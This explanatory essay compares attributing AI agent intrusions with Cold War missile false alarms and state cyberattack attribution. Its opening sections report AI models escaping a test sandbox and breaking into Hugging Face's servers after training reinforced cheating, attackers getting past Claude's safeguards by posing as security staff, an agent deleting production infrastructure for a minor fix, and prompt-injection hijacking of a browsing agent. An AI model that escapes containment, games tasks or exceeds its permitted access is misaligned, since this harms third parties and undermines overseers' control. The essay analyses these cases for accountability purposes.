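# Attributing AI incidents to states or to the AI's own behavior

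## What it means to attribute an AI incident

Attribution means deciding who or what caused an incident and who is accountable for it. This is harder when the intruder is an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. A government, a criminal, or a careless user may be behind the agent, or nobody may have intended the incident.

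An AI incident can be attributed to a state or to the AI's own behavior, as two cases show. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the American AI company Anthropic attributed a series of intrusions to a Chinese state-sponsored group, meaning hackers it judged to work for the Chinese government or under its direction. The group had used Anthropic's model Claude, which by the company's estimate did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps. In the second case, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent had broken into its servers, but did not identify the model driving the agent. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had escaped the test environment during an internal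 test of hacking skill and tried to obtain the answers.

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions but still could not tell whose model had carried them out. In its disclosure, the company considered two explanations, a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or a freely downloadable model without any, and both assumed an attacker. It did not consider that a developer might have been testing its own model with the refusals turned down. Most investigators would have started with the same assumption. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a Hoover Institution essay that predates such agents, Herbert Lin notes that attribution usually begins only after someone has concluded that foul play occurred, and that some behavior looks so deliberate that investigators presume malice before they have a suspect. But an AI agent can behave as an attacker would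 even when there is no attacker.

### The questions inside "who did it?"

Lin separates three answers to who is responsible: a machine, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. Which one to look for depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. A company that wants to stop the damage needs to identify the machine, while a government considering sanctions needs to identify the party ultimately responsible. Forensics alone cannot identify that party, because the judgment also involves law, policy and politics.

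Someone sets an AI agent's goal, and the agent works out and carries out the steps, including some that person never considered. Attributing an incident therefore involves several separate questions. Which machine or model acted? Who operated it, meaning who ran it and held the account? Who set its goal? Did it go beyond that goal? Which company or state is responsible for the result?

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, similarly divide attribution for autonomous cyber weapons into technical (whose system acted), operational (who deployed it) and command (who commanded the deployment). They hold that a finding at one level does not entail a finding at another. They assume that a state fielded the system, so their scheme does not cover an agent that nobody sent.

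In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) ask only which operator deployed the agent, and they explain why a victim can rarely find out. The victim sees traffic and damage. The company that hosts the model has provider records, its logs of accounts and prompts, but does not see what the agent does to other people's systems, so neither can trace the damage to an account on its own. They propose planting distinctive content where the agent will read it, then having the host search its logs for that content within a narrow window of time. This does not work if the operator runs the model on its own hardware. Even a successful search identifies only an account and does not show whether the account holder asked for the harm.

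A hypothetical case from Lin, with an AI agent added, shows how much the answers can differ. In Lin's original, someone attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen and member of a Russian crime group, controls Karen's computer from Greece. Two weeks earlier, Sergey, who runs the group, had dinner with his friend Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's security service. Ivan complained about activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco, but neither man mentioned hacking.

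Now suppose George has an agent do the typing. He rents a model from an American company and tells the agent to steal a software firm's customer list. The agent can't get past the firm's defenses, but it works out that the Defense Department computer has a copy of the list and breaks in there instead.

| Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Which machine or model acted? | Karen's computer sent the traffic; an American company's model chose the steps |
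| Who operated it? | George, from Greece |
| Who set its goal? | George, on behalf of a Russian crime group |
| Did it go beyond that goal? | Yes: George wanted a firm's customer list and never mentioned the Defense Department |
| Which company or state answers for it? | Open to argument: the crime group, the model's developer, perhaps Russia for tolerating the group |

Ivan's service did not order the attack, but an investigator who learned about the dinner might conclude that it had, because the state, motive and target would fit together.

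### Misuse, unsanctioned action and misaligned behavior

Misuse is harm that an AI system does because a person directed it to. The intrusions that Anthropic reported are misuse, no matter how much of the work Claude did. An unsanctioned action is an act by an AI agent that neither its developer nor its user ordered or wanted. The Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest example so far. Misaligned behavior follows from goals or habits the developer did not intend the model to have. It is one possible cause of unsanctioned action, though people often treat the two as the same thing.

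A badly specified task can be enough to cause an incident. Chocron and colleagues imagine a customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations, which discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing people. Weak limits on what an agent can do can also be enough. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) cite a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the production environment, and caused a 13-hour outage. They describe the system as working as designed, so the design evidently let an agent assigned a minor fix delete live infrastructure.

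Real incidents tend to have several of these causes at once. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that training had reinforced a habit of cheating, that some of the test tasks may have had no known solution, that the agents got around their isolation controls, and that an internal team had seen early signs but the people handling the response did not grasp their importance. The intrusion might not have happened if any one of these had been absent, so "the model was misaligned" is a true but incomplete account of the incident.

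*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), sorts harms by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user is the adversary. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. "Knowingly" is used broadly enough to include an instinctive bias from training. In a mistake, there is no adversary. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The paper warns that these classes overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

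A hijacked agent is a more ordinary case that combines unsanctioned behavior with misuse. Chocron and colleagues describe a browsing agent that reads an instruction planted on a web page and starts sending out private data. The act is unsanctioned because neither the agent's user nor its developer wanted it, and it is also misuse because the person who planted the instruction did. An investigator who stops after clearing the user will miss that person.

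An unsanctioned action is also not necessarily hostile. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the break-in, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His conclusion carries more weight than the same claim from OpenAI would, because Hugging Face was the victim. But it says little about the severity of the harm, since an agent can do as much damage without hostile intent as with it. An unsanctioned action also doesn't by itself amount to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses that phrase for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This incident doesn't fit that description, because Hugging Face expelled the agents and OpenAI stopped the test runs.

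### Two opposite errors

False state attribution means blaming a government for something it did not direct. AI agents make this error easier to make. Anthropic observed that its intruders reached an operational scale typical of nation-state campaigns with little human involvement. Once a model in a test can reach a similar scale unasked, scale is no longer strong evidence that a state is responsible. Hugging Face named no government and reported the break-in to law enforcement. If it had accused one, an innocent party would have faced the consequences, and the accusation would have drawn attention away from the real source, OpenAI's agents, which were still attacking OpenAI's own network three days after Hugging Face went public.

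The opposite error is to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse when people gave the order. Malik and colleagues show how a commander could use this excuse. An autonomous system is released at one time and attacks at another, so the commander can claim not to have known what it would specifically do, and sometimes that will be true. But the share of the work a machine does is a poor measure of who gave the order. The people behind the intrusions in Anthropic's report did perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the work and probably could not have listed every step Claude took, but they chose the victims and authorized the attacks.

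Guarding against one of these errors makes the other more likely. An investigator who requires proof of a human order before naming a state will seldom accuse an innocent government, but will miss more guilty ones. Presuming that a state is behind any capable intrusion has the opposite effect. The parties also have unequal reasons to be candid. A government that ordered an attack benefits if people blame a runaway agent. OpenAI's admission that the models were its own is believable because it went against the company's interests. Its statement that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed" reduces its blame, so outsiders have more reason to check that claim.

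### The developer as the answer

Some critics hold the developer responsible whatever the model did, rather than attributing an incident to a state or to the AI itself. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that talk of an agent acting on its own draws some criticism away from OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) strengthens his case by reporting that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

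Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology took a different view in the same newspaper. He considered the attack almost entirely self-directed and was most struck by the agent's apparently independent choice of Hugging Face as a target. The two are mostly answering different questions. Cools is talking about who is responsible for the intrusion, and Shea-Blymyer about how far the agents went beyond their goal. But Cools overreaches when he adds that the system simply followed its prompt. The prompt asked for complex attack paths within a test, and one agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized".

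California has put part of Cools's view into law. Assembly Bill 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defense in a civil suit, that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Under the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, defendants can still raise other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so the court still has to apportion blame.

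That argument will be hardest over foreseeability. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law article, argues that an AI system's autonomy shields its user, deployer and developer by obscuring what they intended and could have foreseen. The article proposes relying on things a court can observe: how the system pursues goals, as a stand-in for intent; how it predicts outcomes, as a stand-in for foresight; and what safety features it has, as a measure of the care its makers took. The aim is to trace fault to people without treating the software as a legal person.

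Holding the developer responsible works best when the developer also ran the agents and set their task, as OpenAI did. It works less well for the 2025 intrusions. Anthropic built Claude, but its operators got its help by posing as employees of legitimate security firms, and a rule that held only the developer responsible would excuse them. Such a rule would also not identify the cause, which the company needs to know to decide whether to retrain its model, rebuild its test environment or close a spy's account.

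### Why rivals need the right answer

How governments respond to each other after an AI incident depends on who or what they think caused it. *Infinite Potential*, a report from the research organization RAND (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes simulated meetings of senior US security officials about a global cyberattack. Participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent.

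A shared danger gives both sides a reason to work together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes research on managing AI's risks as often an "area of mutual interest" for competing nations and companies, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at American AI companies. Their agreement concerns research priorities and binds no government, but it shows that specialists from rival countries can describe some of the dangers in the same terms.

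If Washington and Beijing both conclude that an intrusion came from an AI agent nobody had ordered to attack, each gains by telling the other how the agent escaped control, because the same failure could happen to either of them next. If each instead believes that the other ordered the attack, sharing that information would show an enemy what worked, and each would treat the other's denials as part of the operation. A government that mistakes an ordered attack for an accident may end up explaining its defenses to the attacker.

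## 1960 to 1995: false alarms read as enemy attacks

Hugging Face's investigators assumed that an attacker was behind the agent in their servers. Several times during the Cold War and just after it, warning equipment reported an enemy attack that was not happening, and the officers watching for nuclear missiles were similarly tempted to assume an enemy was responsible. Declassified records and later histories show in fair detail who believed these alarms, for how long, and what changed their minds.

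### How missile warning worked

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), a report by two US senators to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes the US warning system. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. The two methods relied on different physical effects, so each served as a check on the other. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analyzed the data and sent the results to other command posts. These included posts at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Some of the sensors also sent data directly to those posts, so officers there could compare NORAD's analysis with the raw data.

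Duty officers first evaluated a warning in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held more than 3,700 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. They held four threat assessment conferences, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

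Officials had little time to assess an alarm. A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine could take less. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA. According to Gates, the president would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

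### The moon and the sun

On October 5, 1960, a new radar at Thule, Greenland, signaled to NORAD with 99.9 percent certainty that a massive Soviet attack was under way. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) explains that the radar had picked up the rising moon. Its designers had not expected an echo from the moon, so the 99.9 percent figure could reflect only the explanations they had thought of. Scientists found a reliable fix within a few weeks.

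It is unclear how frightened anyone was. Wright notes that officers calmly check the system in some accounts, while others describe a "sense of panic". Popular versions also disagree on the size of the supposed attack. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* gives dozens of missiles, and Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* gives nearly 1,000. The National Security Archive, which had access to a formerly top-secret official history, reports only that people quickly understood the warning to be false. Today I Found Out also repeats a story that NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. The question would have been sensible, because Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York and his own forces were unlikely to bomb the city he was visiting. But a retelling is weak evidence that the question ended the alarm.

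A solar flare caused a more dangerous confusion on May 23, 1967. It produced the largest burst of radio noise yet recorded, and the sun was in view of all three early-warning radar sites, in Alaska, Greenland and England. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, a 2016 article by Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, reports that people took the noise for enemy jamming. Commanders regarded full-scale jamming of such radars as a potential act of war, and bomber crews prepared to take off. People had made the same mistake in World War II, when supposed radar jamming turned out to come from the sun.

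People outside the radar system corrected the mistake. The Air Force had opened a solar forecasting center in 1965, with one forecaster and one observer, and then moved it into NORAD's complex. Its staff used observations of the sun to convince NORAD's leaders that the sun was the likely cause. This took about ten minutes, according to National Geographic. Knipp and colleagues argue that launching the bombers could have been very provocative and perhaps impossible to reverse. The storm was disrupting the radio links used to recall bombers, and the Air Force trained crews to complete their mission unless they received a clear recall.

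It is harder to establish how close the bombers came to launching. Knipp and colleagues rely partly on the memories of participants, some of them co-authors, and on memorial tributes to the officer who led the forecasters. An earlier Air Force account mentions a "near incident" without describing it. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* column reports that no detailed accounts exist of what happened at each bomber base, though some crews apparently reached the runway. No bombers took off, so the column's headline, in which the forecasters "avert war", overstates the evidence.

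### A test program and a faulty chip

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, without him on board. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) contains the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent President Jimmy Carter, with a covering memo by a White House military aide. A simulated attack used for testing had entered the live warning display. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the display did not match the data they were receiving directly from the sensors. For example, it showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but working radars detected none. Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the threat false in less than six minutes.

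The simulation was convincing by design. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that it had the pattern of an all-out strike against command centers, bombers and land-based missiles.

Several popular details of this alarm are doubtful:

- **The wrong tape.** Gulf News blames a "war game" tape, and in the usual version someone loaded it by mistake. According to the National Security Archive, the software was running in a test of NORAD's computers when it somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.
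- **Nuclear forces on alert.** The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. He was writing in secret to the president, but he also had a system of his own to defend.
- **Six minutes of worry.** A headline on a later posting by the National Security Archive has NORAD concluding that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. This is hard to reconcile with Brown's account.

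The best-known story about the 1979 false alarm may actually describe one in 1980. In Gates's memoir, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski didn't wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. He was a minute from calling the president when Odom told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association dates it to June 3, 1980. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November. But the June alarm began in the middle of the night, as in Gates's account, and a fault that month was putting twos and zeros on the screens, which would fit the figure of 2,200.

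That fault came from a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers there phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and the duty controller had bomber crews start their engines as a precaution.

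Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, an airborne command post took off in the Pacific after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The Pentagon's duty officer had convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack, but such a conference automatically triggered certain precautions, including the launch of that aircraft.

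On June 6, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. It reproduced the false warning, and bomber crews started their engines again. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the statement.

### Two alarms on the other side

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm in September 1983, when its relations with the United States were tense. On September 1, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review, completed in 1990, which concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" in 1983.

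On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he had expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five, and that he did not trust the new satellite system. Ground radars then detected no missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

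Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether a warning was real. He had no launch button, though some popular versions have him refusing to press one. People far above him would have decided whether to launch. If he had reported the attack as real, they might have waited for radar to confirm it, but nobody knows what they would have done. Most of what we know about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, in which he said the chance that the alarm was false had seemed about even.

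The last case came after the Soviet Union dissolved. On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the coast of Norway. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but its path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Petrov's reasoning would not have helped here, because an attack could plausibly begin with a single missile, whose nuclear explosion high above Russia could blind its radars. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and within minutes the trackers could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

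Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Much of the public evidence is this statement, which he made during an unpopular war in Chechnya, when he had reason to look decisive. It does not show that anyone advised him to launch, though many retellings describe the incident as one of the times the world came closest to nuclear war.

### Why "enemy" was the default answer

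A warning system compares signals with the pattern of an attack and treats any close enough match as a possible attack until someone finds another explanation. The system usually doesn't contain that explanation itself; the Thule radar, for example, had no category for the moon. Hart and Goldwater describe a problem of balance, in which detectors sensitive enough not to miss a launch also reacted to harmless things. Missing a real attack could have meant losing the command posts, while a false alarm usually wasted some fuel and sleep.

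As a result, even a very good match was weak evidence of an attack. Suppose a real attack would come once in a hundred years. American officers were holding about 98 display conferences a year on possible threats, so only about one such warning in 10,000 would be real. Those odds are hard to keep in mind when a warning comes at night. At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon phoned Odom to report a missile launched from a submarine off the coast of Oregon. He told Brzezinski that he had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

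Officers recognized most of these alarms as false by checking independent sensors or asking whether the supposed attack made sense. Neither check was enough in every case. The attack simulated in November 1979 was entirely plausible, and only the sensors showed that it wasn't happening. The Norwegian rocket was real, so a second sensor would have detected it too, and the trackers had to wait to see where it went.

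In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles near the Kuril Islands to train its troops. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that one missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected the launch, but officers still had to work out its purpose.

### Sagan's argument and the reply

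In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident" to argue that such alarms were more than bad luck. Perrow held that serious accidents will eventually happen, however careful people are, in a system whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and where one failure quickly leads to the next. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can fail.

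Much of what happened in 1979 and 1980 supports him. The false warnings of June 1980 came from a message sent to check the lines, so a safety measure caused the alarm. Before November 1979, NORAD had wanted a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. After that month's false alarm, Brown assured Carter that such an incident could no longer happen, but seven months later a different fault led bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD's chronology, which the National Security Archive published as *3/6 June False Indications*, lists a smaller version of that fault on May 28, six days before the main alarm.

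Sagan also objected that officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape instead of admitting organizational failings. That is only partly fair, given what they did after June 1980. NORAD changed the format of its line-checking messages so that they no longer looked like attack messages with the numbers left at zero. It also installed a display that let its own officers see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

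Defenders of the system reply that people recognized every alarm as false. Brown told Carter after the 1979 incident that "the systems worked as designed". He went further in a 1980 memo that Time quotes, telling Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 the machines had produced false information, people had recognized it, and the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Huessy later argued in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* that critics exaggerate the danger, since no alarm ever led to a missile attack conference.

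But this record can hardly show whether the system was very safe or very lucky, because survivors would find in either case that every alarm had ended well. If one of the alarms had led to a nuclear war, there would probably be few survivors and no Senate report about it. Four threat assessment conferences are also too few to tell safety from luck. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance that all four ended well.

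This objection also has limits, because it applies only to failures large enough to destroy the record. If bombers had taken off by mistake and turned back, or aides had woken a president to decide on retaliation, plenty of evidence would have survived. None of the American alarms described here got that far, which counts in favor of Brown and the senators.

The record of false alarms tells us less about what would happen in a crisis. Sagan noted that officers might have been jumpier if tensions had been high or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the false warnings. Wright adds that some surprises may be so rare that they have not happened yet. Brown's confidence in "human safeguards" also applied only to his own side. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could launch a semi-automatic nuclear strike under conditions such as nuclear explosions and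 loss of contact with the leadership. It left the remaining decisions to a few officers in a bunker.

Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers, who were good at recognizing false data, could have dealt with a real attack that began with false data. Officers who have seen many false alarms may be slow to believe a true one.

### The agreement of 1971

Washington and Moscow had already agreed on how to handle some of these situations in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, signed on September 30, 1971. Each government promised to guard against accidental or unauthorized use of its own nuclear weapons. Each would immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of any unidentified objects or signs of interference on its warning systems, if the event could create a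 risk of war. Each would also give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its territory in the other's direction. For urgent messages they would use the hotline, the direct link between the two capitals. A 1976 protocol updated the hotline arrangements and apparently remained secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive.

An unauthorized launch is in some ways like an unsanctioned action by an AI agent. The launch is real and the weapon belongs to a state, but that state's government did not want it to happen. The agreement requires the government to report the launch without waiting to be accused, and to try to make the weapon harmless.

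Such candor was hard after the false alarm of November 1979. Five days after the alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter that it had been "fraught with a tremendous danger". The National Security Archive concludes that the Soviets had surely read about it in the American press, though Soviet intelligence may have noticed something earlier. The United States replied that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply was needlessly insulting and that the United States could not really fault the Soviets for worrying.

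Shulman had a point, because aircraft took off in response to the false attack on NORAD's screens, and Soviet officers could have seen them without knowing the reason. When journalists asked in 1980 whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, a US defense official could only hope that the Soviets had safeguards as good as his own.

In 1995, Norway gave proper notice, and the failure was inside the Russian government. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026 could fail because a government is reluctant to admit a mistake or because a message never reaches the people who need it.

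### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

In a false alarm, there is no attack, and officers have to find that out. When an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the intrusion is real, and the only doubt is about who or what was responsible. A second sensor would not have helped Hugging Face, because it would only have confirmed the break-in.

A false missile alarm became obvious once no missiles arrived. In November 1979, anyone who believed the attack shown on NORAD's screens was real would have learned the truth within about half an hour. No comparable event reveals the mistake when investigators blame the wrong government for an intrusion, and some mistaken attributions of cyberattacks have lasted much longer. But investigators usually have days or weeks to check their conclusion before a government has to respond, while missile crews had minutes.

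Asking whether the attack makes sense is also less useful with AI incidents. Petrov could compare the alarm with a fairly clear idea of what an American first strike would look like. But an AI agent that is good at breaking into networks will take sensible steps toward its target whether or not anyone wanted it to attack that target.

The 1995 rocket is the closest parallel among these cases. The launch was real, and the radar tracked it correctly. The only doubt was about who had launched it and why, and the people who launched it had already sent that information to Moscow.

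## 1998 to 2024: how cyberattacks are attributed to states

Unlike Norway in 1995, hackers give no advance notice, so investigators must identify them from the traces they leave. Since the late 1990s, intelligence agencies and private security companies have become fairly good at this. They have traced some intrusions to a particular military unit and even to the building where it works. But they have also suspected governments of attacks that teenagers carried out.

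### From a trace to a name

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) treats attribution as a matter of degree. This departed from the common view that attribution is a technical puzzle investigators either solve or fail to solve. In the paper's account, investigators reduce their uncertainty by asking how the intruders carried out the attack, what kind of operation it was, and who was responsible and why. Someone must then decide which findings to publish.

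Lin illustrates these steps with a well-known case. In February 2013, the American security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group it called APT1. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for hackers who run long campaigns.

The technical question is how the intruders got in and what they did there. Investigators usually start from indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an intrusion that other defenders can check against their own records. An indicator can be a single fact, such as an internet address, or a file signature, a short code calculated from a program's contents that stays the same as long as the program does. It can also be a pattern of behavior, such as a certain style of deceptive email to junior staff followed by logins from one machine to the next. Mandiant found large volumes of traffic from addresses that belonged to internet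 providers in Shanghai. The hackers' keyboard was set to simplified Chinese in most of the sessions in which they controlled a victim's computer remotely.

The operational question is whether these traces came from a single break-in or a campaign, how much preparation the operation took, and what the intruders were after. Mandiant concluded that one organization had spied on a wide range of victims from 2006 to 2013. Another company might have counted more or fewer intrusions as the group's work, because the industry has no common method for deciding which ones belong together.

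To answer the strategic question of who was responsible and why, Mandiant relied mostly on evidence from outside the victims' networks. APT1 had targeted industries that China considered strategic. Unit 61398 of the Chinese army had a similar mission and resources, and worked in the part of Shanghai where much of the activity seemed to originate. The unit recruited English speakers trained in network security, and a state-owned telephone company had given it special fiber-optic lines. Mandiant had high confidence that APT1 was associated with the unit. The only alternative it offered was that another secret organization had run a years-long spying campaign "right outside of Unit 61398's gates".

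After Mandiant published the report, the group's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level for almost 160 days, according to Rid and Buchanan, and traffic from China nearly overwhelmed Mandiant's websites. In May 2014, the US Justice Department indicted five officers of the same unit.

Investigators become less certain as they move from how an intrusion happened to why. They can often read the method of entry from the files on a victim's machine, but they can only form theories about the motive and test them. They do not always take the questions in order, since a spy agency sometimes hears of an operation before anyone has found a technical trace. How hard investigators look depends largely on the damage, so many intrusions that seem harmless never get a full investigation.

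The last step, linking the hackers to a government, is also where prejudice can do the most harm. Rid and Buchanan give a hypothetical example based on the 2012 attack that disabled 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company. If Saudi investigators discovered that the hackers were a few local Shia activists, they might wrongly assume that Iran had given the orders, even without evidence of any link to Tehran. International law has a separate test for whether a state is responsible for hackers it supports or tolerates.

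### The kinds of evidence

No kind of evidence is reliable in every case, and intruders can fake most kinds. A false flag is evidence planted to make an attack look like someone else's.

| Evidence | What it can show | How strong it is | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure: servers, addresses, domain names | Links between intrusions; sometimes a customer's name | Good for linking intrusions, weak for naming a country | Intruders send traffic through other people's computers abroad |
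| Tools: the programs used | Common authorship or a common supplier | Strong if the code is rare, weak if anyone can get it | Intruders copy, buy or steal code |
| Habits of work: methods, care, mistakes | Training, size of the group, sometimes a real name | Very strong when someone slips up | Careful groups slip up less, and can imitate others |
| Language: words in the code, computer settings | The language the authors use | Weak alone | A forger needs only a few words or a changed setting |
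| Working hours | A time zone | Weak alone | Intruders can shift their hours or alter timestamps |
| Choice of targets | Who would benefit | Useful for narrowing the list of suspects | Several parties may want the same thing |
| Secret intelligence: intercepts, informants | Who gave the order | Potentially the strongest | Outsiders can't check it, and sources can be wrong |

*Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, a practitioner's guide that builds on the same model, covers much of this ground under six headings, such as tooling, infrastructure and the victim's profile. The six don't include secret intelligence, and private analysts seldom have any, which is one reason Rid and Buchanan think only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty.

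Technical evidence is often more useful for linking two intrusions than for identifying who carried them out. Lin gives the example of typing rhythm, which can be distinctive enough to single out one person. Investigators can name that person only if a database already links the rhythm to a name. Otherwise, they can conclude only that the same unknown person was typing in both intrusions.

A hacking tool is better evidence of who carried out an attack when fewer people could have had it, and a common tool rules out almost nobody. Stuxnet, the malicious program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shared important parts with a later spying program called Duqu. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both, because the shared code was complex and not in circulation. Whoever wrote Stuxnet also needed detailed knowledge of the centrifuges, and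 probably centrifuges of the same model for testing, which few governments could have managed.

Language and working hours are easier to fake. In 2014, the Russian company Kaspersky described a spying program whose developers had used Spanish slang and Spanish computer settings. Its researchers thought a non-native speaker was unlikely to have chosen the slang, but a forger could have looked it up. In the 2014 indictment, American prosecutors noted that the Chinese officers' machines requested instructions during Shanghai business hours and were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and on weekends. Rid and Buchanan call such patterns easy to fake, though investigators widely use them to support a theory they already hold.

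Hackers' mistakes produced most of the convincing evidence in the published cases that the two scholars examined. For example, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike found that a hacker with the handle "cpyy" had registered internet domains using details that led to Chen Ping. Chen had posted photographs in an online album called "office", and the researcher used the buildings and equipment in them to locate the headquarters of another Chinese army unit in Shanghai. Several independent details agreed in this case, though some leading security companies are skeptical of research into hackers' online identities. Relying on mistakes works less well against the most skilled intruders, who make the fewest.

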